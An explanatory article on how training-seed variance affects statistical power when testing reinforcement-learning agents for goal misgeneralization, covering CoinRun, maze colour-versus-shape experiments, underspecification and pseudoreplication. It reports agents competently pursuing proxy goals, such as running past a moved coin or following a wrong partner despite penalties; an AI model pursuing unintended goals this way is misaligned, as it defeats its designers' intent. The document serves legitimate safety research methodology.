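# Training-seed variance and statistical power when comparing an agent's behavior across test conditions

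## What is being compared when an agent is tested under changed conditions?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives observations of an environment, such as the pixels of a video game, and chooses actions. Some outcomes give it a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights, the numbers that determine which action it takes after each observation, so that actions that led to reward become more likely. After enough practice the agent usually plays well, but you can't tell from this which goal it is pursuing, because two different goals can lead to the same actions in every situation it encountered in training.

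To tell such goals apart, researchers change one feature of the environment after training and check whether the agent's behavior changes. But two agents trained with the same code, settings and task can react differently to the same change, even if only the random numbers drawn during training differed. A difference measured on one agent, or even three, may therefore not recur when someone repeats the training.

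### CoinRun with the coin moved

The best-known experiment of this sort uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and play stops when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

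A level is one layout of the game. A program generates each level from its own number, so the supply is practically unlimited. An episode is one playthrough of a level by a trained agent whose weights no longer change. A run is one complete training process, which produces one trained agent. Each run begins from a training seed, the number that starts the random number generators used in training and so fixes the initial weights, the training levels and the agent's random exploration. Researchers also call a level's number a "seed", so the two are easy to confuse, but only a new training seed produces a different agent.

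In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used CoinRun to test which goal an agent had learned. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned exactly the same reward. Both are candidate goals, meaning that they fit the agent's training behavior but would lead to different behavior if the coin were somewhere else. For testing, the experimenters put the coin at a random reachable spot, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Each version of the environment in which a chosen feature, here the coin's position, is set a particular way is a test condition.

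The agent could also have learned "go to the wall" instead of "go to the right", because the wall marked the end of every training level. To test this, the experimenters made the wall permeable. When the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right 100% of the time (n = 114). The training algorithm also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward, and the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent therefore kept going past the point its critic rated highest, and "go to the right" described its actions better than "go to the wall".

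In another of their experiments, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so no position was favored. They then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding episodes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. An agent's preference rate is the share of its episodes in which it takes a given object first.

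### Wrong goal or lost skill

An agent can also do badly in a changed environment because it can no longer act competently there, whatever its goal. This is a capability failure, which Langosco and colleagues illustrate in their conference slides by altering the contrast of the CoinRun image. In goal misgeneralization, the agent competently pursues a goal in the new environment, but not the goal that the training reward specified.

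In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles and followed that partner, repeatedly incurring penalties. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise, the case counts as a capability failure.

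Langosco and colleagues give the distinction a mathematical form. Take τ to be a trajectory, the full record of an agent's states and actions. They compute its probability in two ways:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R), a weighted average over possible reward functions R, where p(τ | R) is the chance that something pursuing R would produce τ
- p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d), a weighted average over fixed rules d that map observations to actions with no goal behind them

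The weights η give the prior plausibility of each R or d. If the reward is low but p_agt exceeds p_dev on average, the case is goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, trajectories toward the goal's former location scored 14.1 on −log p_agt and 30 on −log p_dev (lower means more probable), which put the probability of goal-directedness at 0.9999. Trajectories of a policy that had only memorized a route scored 72 and 69, for a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence for CoinRun is behavioral. The experimenters counted an agent as incapable if it died or got stuck on ordinary training levels, and as misgeneralizing if it missed a moved coin and reached the end.

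### Coins taken by accident

An agent running right through a level will sometimes hit a coin it isn't seeking, so a raw coin rate of, say, 50% cannot be interpreted without knowing how often this happens. Langosco and colleagues measured this by making the coin invisible and recording how often an agent still picked it up. The quantity of interest is then a contrast, the difference between one agent's behavior in two test conditions. Here, it is the agent's coin rate with the coin visible minus its coin rate with the coin invisible.

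Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin somewhat less often than expected from the baseline, so seeing the coin apparently still influenced them a little. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, however, their agents earned nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not. The two groups used different training algorithms and networks, which may fully explain the discrepancy, but training may also have produced different agents by chance.

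Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured accidental contact in *CoinRun* another way. Their trained agent took the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a crude script that cycled at random through three rightward moves took it in 55.50%, so accidental contact is evidently very common in this game. The remaining 3.63 percentage points are hard to interpret because the script differs from the agent in skill as well as in any tendency to seek coins, and the experimenters think it plausible that the agent was just better at staying alive. An invisible coin avoids this problem because the same agent plays in both conditions.

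In a maze, an agent can step on one object by accident on its way to another, so preference rates measured there also need a baseline. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested one agent in mazes that held a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. Based on that one agent, they treated a rate of 80% as a full preference.

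### What the sample sizes count

In Langosco and colleagues' paper, n = 102 and n = 114 count occasions on which an agent did something in a test, and n = 950 counts game images shown to the critic. None of these is the number of agents trained. Langosco and colleagues describe training "an agent" in each experiment and report that the behavior was consistent across "multiple random seeds", but they don't say how many seeds they used or how similar the agents' rates were.

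The 102 episodes could have come from one agent playing all of them, seventeen agents playing six each, or 102 agents playing one each. At about 30 GPU hours per run, training would have taken roughly 30, 510 or 3,060 GPU hours. If one agent played every episode, 89% means that this agent doesn't take the gem about one time in nine. With seventeen agents, fifteen that always took the gem and two that never did would have produced almost the same result, 90 gems out of 102, or 88%. The percentage and n are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

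One well-documented agent is enough to show that goal misgeneralization happens at all, which was the paper's main purpose. But later readers would be wrong to take 89% as the rate at which this kind of training produces this kind of preference.

Reporting has improved unevenly since. Shah and colleagues state both counts for their CoinRun replication. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, plot means over seeds with a band of one standard error (a term explained below). They also revise an earlier finding that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels largely fixed the problem. In a maze where the cheese usually lies in one corner, standard training kept producing corner-seeking agents until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

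In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, using only one training seed per agent. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects with 100 episodes per pair, for a total of more than eight million episodes. They argue that so many related training sequences contain symmetries that serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for patterns across the whole collection, such as shape mattering more than color, but it gives little support to claims about what any one training sequence produces.

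| Experiment | Agents per training procedure | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, yellow gem | not stated | 102 in total |
| Langosco and colleagues, permeable wall | not stated | 114 in total |
| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | 10 | 1,000 per agent |
| Armstrong and colleagues, standard CoinRun agent | 1 | 50,000 |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, cheese in the corner | 8 | 256 levels per agent |
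| Brown and Young, object pairs | 1 | 100 per agent and pair |

### Three claims one experiment may have to support

The number of agents needed depends on the claim the experimenter wants to make. The most modest claim is about one trained agent, for example that it runs past the coin in most levels. Only the levels and the randomness within episodes matter for this claim, so running more episodes is enough to test it. With 50,000 levels, Armstrong and colleagues estimate their agent's coin rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Someone about to deploy that particular agent may need nothing else. Similarly, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the first of eight seeds to map the cheese positions where a trained policy fails, so their map describes only that agent.

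A broader claim is that agents from this training procedure behave this way on average. For that claim, each agent is one sample from all the agents the procedure could have produced, and measuring one very precisely reveals little about the rest. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy, changing only the seed, and measured each time how strongly the model's behavior depended on what the experimenters perturbed, relative to control perturbations. The three gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each run's effect was statistically significant on its own, but the effects differed in sign. Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise found that retraining with another seed could change which object an agent preferred.

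The remaining claim is about the share of agents that behave a certain way, for instance that at least 80% of agents trained this way run past the coin. An average doesn't show that share. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds to train agents with a standard learning method on a simulated gene-therapy task. The agents split into a dense cluster with low returns and a broad spread with better ones. Sixteen of the 50 ended training with a completion rate of 15% or less on the step that later success depended on. A mean over all 50 would look middling and hide that about a third had more or less failed.

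A claim about the share of agents that run past the coin needs results for every agent and a cut-off, fixed in advance, for what coin rate counts as "running past". In another of their games, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents per setting and discarded the best and the worst before testing. That may make an average more stable, but it also removes agents that an estimate of the share needs to include.

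People slide between these claims without noticing, largely because ordinary English allows it. "The agent prefers the gem" can mean any of the three.

### The statistical terms

The three accuracy runs from *Why2Speak* have a mean of 0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.091, about three times the mean. The standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from their mean. The standard error measures how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the whole study with new runs. If the runs are independent, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 0.091/√3, or 0.053. More runs shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, which reflects how much the agents really vary, plus any measurement noise.

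A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of many repeated studies. With only three runs, the usual method extends the interval 4.3 standard errors to either side of the mean, which here gives −0.20 to +0.26. On this evidence, the average effect of the training procedure could be clearly negative, zero or clearly positive.

The same reasoning gives the 89% figure a standard error of 3.1 percentage points and a much narrower interval, roughly 83% to 95%. But this calculation treats the 102 episodes as independent observations. If they all came from one agent, the interval covers only what that agent would do in further mazes.

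A false positive is a finding of a difference where none exists. Researchers commonly call a result significant when data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time without any true difference, and this threshold produces an average of one false positive in every 20 tests of a nonexistent effect. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports one from a comparison of two algorithms with the same true performance, run with five seeds each on a simulated running task. The test gave a probability of 0.031 and a confidence interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564 points, well above zero.

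Effect size is the magnitude of a difference, not the strength of the evidence for it. Colas and colleagues define it as the difference between two means, so the gap between Armstrong's agent and the script is an effect of 3.63 percentage points. Many researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation to get a figure without units. If making the coin visible raised the coin rate by an average of 20 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the change across agents was also 20 points, the standardized effect would be 1.

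Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Most people would call the effect just described large, but a study with five runs and the usual 5% threshold has a power of about 40%, so about three in five such studies would miss it.

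## How much does behavior change when only the training seed changes?

The power calculation above assumed that the effect of making the coin visible varies across agents with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Whether real agents vary that much depends on the task, the training algorithm and, above all, what the experimenter measures. Agents whose training differs only in the seed often earn similar scores on the training task but can still behave very differently in ways the score doesn't capture. Experimenters who test for goals are looking for those differences.

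### What a seed fixes

A seed fixes the initial weights, training levels and exploration, which affect one another as training goes on. Slightly different weights lead to different actions, which lead to different experiences and updates, so a small initial difference can grow throughout training.

A seed controls less when training starts from an existing model. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares several policies (rules for choosing actions) that a robot arm learned from demonstrations. The seed set the initial weights of the two policies trained from scratch, but for the two pretrained ones it affected only the order of the data and the noise. So two studies that each report "three seeds" may have varied different sources of randomness.

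Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same agent, either. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. Because the processor rounds as it adds, a different order can change the last digits of the total, and training can amplify that difference. This is a minor problem when comparing a hundred seeds, because the rounding differences become part of the variation between runs, but it matters more when trying to recreate one odd agent from its seed.

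Even with the training seed fixed, results depend on how the agent is tested. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on eight games from the suite that includes CoinRun, and found that a new random draw of test levels could change a statistical conclusion. The rule for choosing actions mattered even more. A trained network gives each action a probability, and the evaluator can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. In a mining game, agents with identical weights scored an average of 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Purely random play scored 1.17. If two laboratories disagree about an agent's behavior, they should check this setting before attributing the difference to the seed.

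### Ten runs in two groups of five

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve, which plots return (total reward) against training time. The two averages were far apart, with a reported t-statistic (the difference between two means divided by its standard error) of −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

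It is unclear which observations this test treated as independent. The reported t and p-value can't both come from a single t-test on ten final scores, because a t of −9.09 with five runs per group implies a p-value of about 0.00002, or at most 0.0008 if the test allows for unequal variances. The figure's caption mentions an average t-test across the whole of training, so the experimenters probably ran a test at many points along the curves and averaged the results. But successive points on a curve come from the same agent, and an agent that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead a little later, so there are only ten independent observations, however many points the curves have. An average of p-values also doesn't have the usual meaning of a p-value.

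All ten runs came from the same distribution, so Henderson and colleagues' conclusion that seeds alone can create "statistically different distributions" can't be literally right. Even a flawless test would find a false difference in about 5% of such comparisons, and one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five always puts the five best against the five worst. The experiment shows how badly a five-run average can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

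The same paper also shows that seed variance differs widely between algorithms. On a hopping task, the 95% interval for the mean return of the algorithm used in the split experiment was 2,854 to 3,076, within about 4% of the mean. Another algorithm's interval was 607 to 2,370. Both intervals are rough because each comes from five runs, but they differ too much for a single figure for seed variance to cover both algorithms.

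### Similar scores, different habits

Some newer studies find little variation in scores. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) covers agents that learn from recorded data to reach specified goals. Across its algorithms and tasks, the variance of the success rate between seeds averaged 0.001 to 0.006, or a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. These are success rates on the task the agents trained for, and a contrast between test conditions could vary much more. If a contrast varied as little as these success rates, five runs would easily be enough to detect a 20-point effect.

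The robot-arm results are mixed. For one of the policies trained from scratch, scores varied between seeds about as much as they would by chance if every seed had the same underlying success rate. One seed may have had worse initial weights, since it succeeded in 19 of 50 trials and each of the others in 27 or 28. Elsewhere in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, one seed scored 6 out of 10 and another scored 0 out of 10, then 0 out of 10 again in a retest.

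Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured behavior more directly. They trained ten agents on each of 18 simulated movement tasks and calculated how differently two agents from the same algorithm act in the same situation:

V = E_{i,j} E_s [ D(π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s)) ]

Here, s is a situation that agents trained with this algorithm typically encounter, π_i(· | s) is the set of agent i's probabilities for its possible actions in s, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. E is an average, first over situations and then over pairs of agents. V is zero if all the agents act alike. Both standard algorithms tested earned high returns, but the differences between runs were very large. On a running task, one agent started with a small hop, another walked at first, and a third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

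All three agents were running, so their different gaits don't imply different goals, but a difference that is harmless in training can matter once conditions change. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some simulated robots learned to turn a peg around by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on a real robot, where timing and grip are less exact. Policies from other seeds transferred more reliably, so the experimenters trained several and kept the one that performed best when noise was added to its actions. This is sensible engineering, but the chosen policy's success rate is a poor guide to that of a typical run.

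The training algorithm also affects how much the seed matters. Hussing and colleagues give each agent two critics that estimate future reward. The algorithm makes the agent's choices more random where the critics disagree and less random as they come to agree, so that the agent doesn't settle early on whichever action happens to look better. The method reduced the differences between runs about a hundredfold with little loss of return. The test tasks had no rival goals, so it is unclear whether the method would also make agents' goals more alike.

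### Underspecification

Agents that are equally good in training can differ greatly elsewhere when the training procedure is underspecified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different solutions that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which solution it returns.

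Their simplest example is an epidemic in which infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with five days. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second. With more extreme pairs, D'Amour and colleagues got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The pair their fitting procedure found depended on its starting value of D, much as the result of training a network can depend on the initial weights.

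They then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed, and tested them on ordinary photographs and on harder sets.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
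| Coarse pixels | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The seeds differed about twenty times as much on coarsely pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On other tests they differed only slightly more than on ordinary images, so changing the test condition doesn't always reveal large differences. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also barely predicted which models would do well on the corrupted ones, partly because the 50 models were almost tied on the ordinary photographs, with differences no larger than chance errors would produce. Ordinary accuracy therefore can't help anyone choose among seeds, though it may still help in comparing very different models.

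D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor the wrong solution. Models trained identically except for the seed should then all fail in the same way. If they fail in different ways, the data did not determine which solution they learned.

Langosco and colleagues describe their CoinRun and maze experiments as underspecified, since the training reward fits more than one goal, yet they found consistent behavior across seeds. This can happen when a network and its training algorithm favor one solution so strongly that almost every seed leads to it. Underspecification makes it possible for seeds to disagree, but you have to train many agents to find out how much they do.

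### A hundred agents in one maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this for the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. They first noticed a flaw in the original maze. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, and this erased lines about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time, so an agent that went to the gem often couldn't see the line.

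They therefore redrew the objects in pure colors, fixed the maze at 5 × 5 squares and removed dead ends, so that neither object could block the only path to the other. These changes also cut the compute for a run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. They could have reported this as a successful replication, but they trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels.

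When the alternative was a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A researcher who trained only one agent and tested it with the green line could have concluded that agents follow color or that they follow shape, depending on the seed. When the line was blue, some agents were no longer competent.

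That last result shows why Ramanauskas and Şimşek plot preference against capability. An agent that navigates well but has no preference will take each object about half the time, and so will an agent that wanders until it bumps into something. Their episode lengths differ, though, because a trained agent reaches an object in about 4 steps on average and a random one in about 96. The plot shows each agent as a dot, with its preference rate on the vertical axis and its mean episode length on the horizontal axis. A dot at 50% and 4 steps is a competent agent without a preference, while one at 50% and 96 steps is a capability failure. The most worrying pattern is two dots at the competent end, one high and one low, because those agents are equally skilled but pursue different things.

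The mean number of steps isn't a perfect measure of skill. An agent that gets stuck in a minority of levels could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, although this rarely happened. The rate on the vertical axis also needs careful interpretation. Accidental contact should cap it at about 80%, but some agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green one more often than that. They may have mistaken the other line for a wall and avoided it.

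### An explanation by color channel

The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and it earns the same reward in each case.

To test whether this explains the split, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on a plain black background. A red line on black doesn't appear in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid will go to the yellow gem. To an observer, this looks like a preference for color over shape.

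If this account is right, agents that choose a green line over a red line should also choose the yellow gem over the red line, and they generally did. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second (R² = 0.56). Little of the remaining 44% can be noise from the test episodes, because with 1,000 levels the standard error of each agent's rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. Either the relationship isn't linear or the agents also differ in some other way.

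The choice of color channel probably explains much of the variation between seeds for yellow lines, but it doesn't explain everything the seed changes. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, and expected the ambiguity to disappear because the line is visible in only one channel. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents still split roughly evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

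### One agent in 512

In the largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, visible in all three grids, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another strongly preferred purple lines and did worse than random play when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

These are real properties of the agents, since each rate was measured over 1,000 levels. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The experimenters also found these agents by searching many measurements per agent for anything unusual. "One in 500" therefore estimates the rate of only one particular oddity, and the share of agents that are odd in some way may be considerably higher.

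### Few newer tests of goals across seeds

There are few direct follow-ups, and the hundred-agent maze experiment seems to have no published replication. Shape had a greater influence in Brown and Young's experiments, which seems to contradict the yellow-gem result. But they used different mazes and objects, and only one seed per training sequence, so the seed isn't necessarily the reason for the discrepancy.

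Outside mazes, *Why2Speak* included three runs with a reward for accuracy and three with a reward for faithful reasoning. The effects in the accuracy runs differed in sign and spanned 0.18 on the study's measure of behavior. The faithful-reasoning runs averaged 0.084, only about 0.06 above the average for the accuracy runs. Changing the seed could therefore matter more than changing the reward, although three runs per reward is very few.

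Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained several seeds per setting in their maze experiments, but the averages they plot don't show whether some agents learned to seek the cheese and others the corner. Publishing each seed's result would take almost no extra work, since they already need those numbers to compute the averages.

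## Can more test episodes replace more training runs?

More test episodes cannot replace more training runs when the claim is about the training procedure. All of an agent's episodes share the effect of its training seed, so running more of them never averages that effect out. Averaging it out requires training more agents, even though training an agent can take hours or days and another thousand test episodes usually take little time.

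### Five agents and 5,000 episodes

In a hypothetical experiment, five agents that differ only in their training seeds each play 1,000 episodes of CoinRun with the coin in a random location. They collect the coin at rates of 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.85 and 0.13, an average of 0.27.

Across all 5,000 episodes, the agents took the coin 1,350 times, a rate of 0.27. Treating the episodes as the sample gives a standard error of √(0.27 × 0.73/5,000) = 0.0063 and a 95% interval of 0.27 ± 0.012. Treating the five agents' rates as the sample gives a standard deviation of 0.325 and a standard error of 0.325/√5 = 0.145. With only five values, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, which gives 0.27 ± 0.40.

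The narrow interval is appropriate for a claim about these five agents, whose average would barely change if they played another 5,000 episodes. But repeating the training would produce five new agents. If none of them resembled the fourth agent, the average would be about 0.13, and if two did, about 0.42. Both values are far outside the narrow interval.

The wide interval runs from −0.13 to 0.67, although no coin rate can be negative. The arithmetic is right, but the method assumes that agents' rates roughly follow a normal distribution. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would give about a fifth of all agents a negative rate. Four of the five actual rates are close to 0.12, and the fifth is 0.85. Cutting the interval off at zero would remove the impossible values, but a mean and a standard deviation would still describe these agents badly. With so few agents, the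 experimenter should report all five rates.

### Which part of the error shrinks

Write p_i for agent i's true coin rate, the rate it would show over unlimited episodes. Across seeds, p_i has a mean μ and a variance σ_b², the between-seed variance. A single episode counts as 1 if the agent takes the coin and 0 if it doesn't, so its outcome varies around p_i with variance p_i(1 − p_i). The average of this quantity over agents is the within-seed variance, σ_w². The variance of the overall mean then follows in two steps:

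- An agent's measured rate over m independent episodes is p_i plus the average of m errors. Its variance across agents is σ_b² + σ_w²/m.
- Averaging over n independently trained agents divides this by n.

The result is

Var(mean) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

More episodes per agent shrink only the last term. However large m becomes, σ_b²/n stays where it is.

In the example, σ_w² is 0.113. The five measured rates have a variance of 0.1054, of which evaluation noise contributes 0.113/1,000, or about 0.0001, so σ_b² is roughly 0.105. The formula then gives the standard error for other combinations of training runs and test episodes.

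| Agents | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.145 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.145 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.073 |

With five agents, increasing the test episodes from 10 to 1,000 per agent reduces the standard error by about 5%. Increasing the number of agents to 20, with 10 episodes each, roughly halves it and takes only 200 test episodes in total instead of 5,000.

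Another way to express the problem is the intraclass correlation, ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), which is the correlation between two episodes played by the same agent. Here it is 0.48. In terms of ρ, the formula becomes

Var(mean) = (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The fraction is the variance the experimenter would get if a different newly trained agent played each episode. The bracket, called the design effect, is the factor by which reusing agents inflates that variance. Here it is about 480, so the 5,000 episodes give about as much precision as ten episodes played by ten different agents.

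Even a small intraclass correlation can make confidence intervals much too narrow when each agent is tested on many episodes. With ρ = 0.01 and 1,000 episodes per agent, the design effect is 11, so an interval that treats pooled episodes as independent is about 3.3 times too narrow.

### Words, leaf bags and seeds

Psychologists and ecologists faced this problem long before agent researchers did. Suppose 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and on average they take longer to read the nouns. If the experimenters average each person's times and treat the people as the sample, a significant result means that other people would probably also be slower on these nouns. It doesn't mean that nouns in general take longer, because two or three odd words may have produced the whole difference. Herbert Clark called this mistaken generalization the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973, though according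 to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman had raised it in 1964.

The name comes from the distinction between fixed and random factors. A factor is fixed if the claim covers only the values tested, as with "coin visible" and "coin invisible". It is random if the tested values are a sample from a larger population to which the claim should apply. Clark argued that psychologists treated words as fixed while making claims about language in general. An experimenter who trains with seeds 1 to 5 and writes about "agents trained this way" has to treat the seed as a random factor, because the claim extends beyond those five seeds.

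Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that treated only people or only words as the sample produced at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. For a test with a 5% threshold, that means a false positive in at least half of experiments. Tests that combined both sources of variation were instead very conservative when words differed little or when everyone responded to the manipulation in much the same way.

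Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes the same problem in ecology. To test whether maple leaves decompose at different rates under one meter and ten meters of water, a researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, waits a month and runs a significance test on the sixteen bags. A significant result is evidence that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Hurlbert calls this pseudoreplication, which he defines as testing for an effect with a measure of error that doesn't fit the hypothesis. The researcher used the variation between bags at the same spot, when testing the effect of depth requires the variation between spots at the same depth. Similarly, testing the effect of a training procedure requires the variation between agents trained with the same procedure, but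 pooled episodes mostly measure the variation within each agent.

Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 experimental field studies, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. He stresses that the fault lies in how data, test and claim are combined, so the same sixteen bags would be fine for comparing the two spots.

His later note on that paper, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993), lists three common forms of pseudoreplication, all of which occur in tests of agents. In simple pseudoreplication, the experimenter trains one agent per procedure and treats its episodes as the sample. In the temporal form, the experimenter treats repeated measurements of one agent as independent, as Henderson and colleagues probably did with points along a learning curve. Pooling the five agents' episodes is the sacrificial form, because the experimenter has real replicates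 but discards the information in their differences. This is perhaps the most frustrating form, because the experimenter has already trained the agents needed for a proper analysis.

Treating the seed as fixed is right for a claim about one particular agent. Even for wider claims, experimenters don't have to draw seed numbers at random. Seeds 1 to 5 are as good as any others, because the size of the number doesn't systematically affect training. However, dropping or replacing seeds after seeing how the agents behave biases the sample.

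### Levels are a sample too

The within-seed variance lumps together several things. Some levels are hard for every agent, some are hard only for particular agents, and an agent that samples its actions can succeed on a level once and fail the next time. To separate these, every agent has to play every level more than once. The outcome for seed s on level m in replay r is then

y_smr = μ + a_s + b_m + (ab)_sm + e_smr

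Here, μ is the overall mean, and the other terms vary around zero:

- a_s is how much better or worse the agent from seed s does on average
- b_m is how easy level m is for all agents
- (ab)_sm is how much easier or harder level m is for this agent than the other terms predict
- e_smr is evaluation noise, which changes each time the same agent replays the same level

Statisticians call this a crossed model because every seed is paired with every level. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) applied it in *Memory or a Clock?* to a small grid world where an agent sees only the squares just ahead and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca used the same 30 seeds to train 30 agents whose network carries information from one step to the next and 30 agents without this kind of memory. Each agent played the same 64 test levels once, then replayed them three times with the same weights but different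 random numbers for choosing actions. The agents with memory succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and those without in 58.9%.

The replays make it possible to estimate the terms one at a time. Disagreement between replays of one agent on one level can only be noise. If an agent's results across levels are more uneven than noise and general difficulty explain, the excess is the seed-by-level term. If agents' overall averages differ by more than these terms explain, the rest is real variation between seeds. With M levels and R replays, and MS for the mean squares in an analysis of variance, the estimates are

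- σ²_noise = MS_noise
- σ²_seed×level = (MS_seed×level − MS_noise)/R
- σ²_seed = (MS_seed − MS_seed×level)/(MR)

Reveron-Fonseca's estimates for the agents without memory are below. Dividing by the 64 levels gives each term's contribution to the differences between agents' test scores.

| Source of variation | Variance in a single episode | 95% interval | Contribution to the variance of a 64-level score |
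|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0012 to 0.0053 | 0.0032 |
| Level | 0.0911 | 0.0820 to 0.1056 | none, since all agents share the levels |
| Seed by level | 0.0184 | 0.0090 to 0.0231 | 0.0003 |
| Noise | 0.1313 | 0.1210 to 0.1413 | 0.0021 |

In a single episode, the seed accounts for only about 1.3% of the variance. Averaging over 64 levels shrinks the noise but not the seed variance, so the seed then accounts for about 58% of the variance between scores and noise for 37%. The noise share is 16% for the agents with memory and 25% for the gap between the two kinds of agent.

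Most of the variation in final success therefore comes from real differences between trained agents, which retesting can't remove. By Reveron-Fonseca's calculation, detecting a true gap of 5 points requires 43 seeds with one evaluation per agent, and tripling the number of test episodes reduces that to 36.

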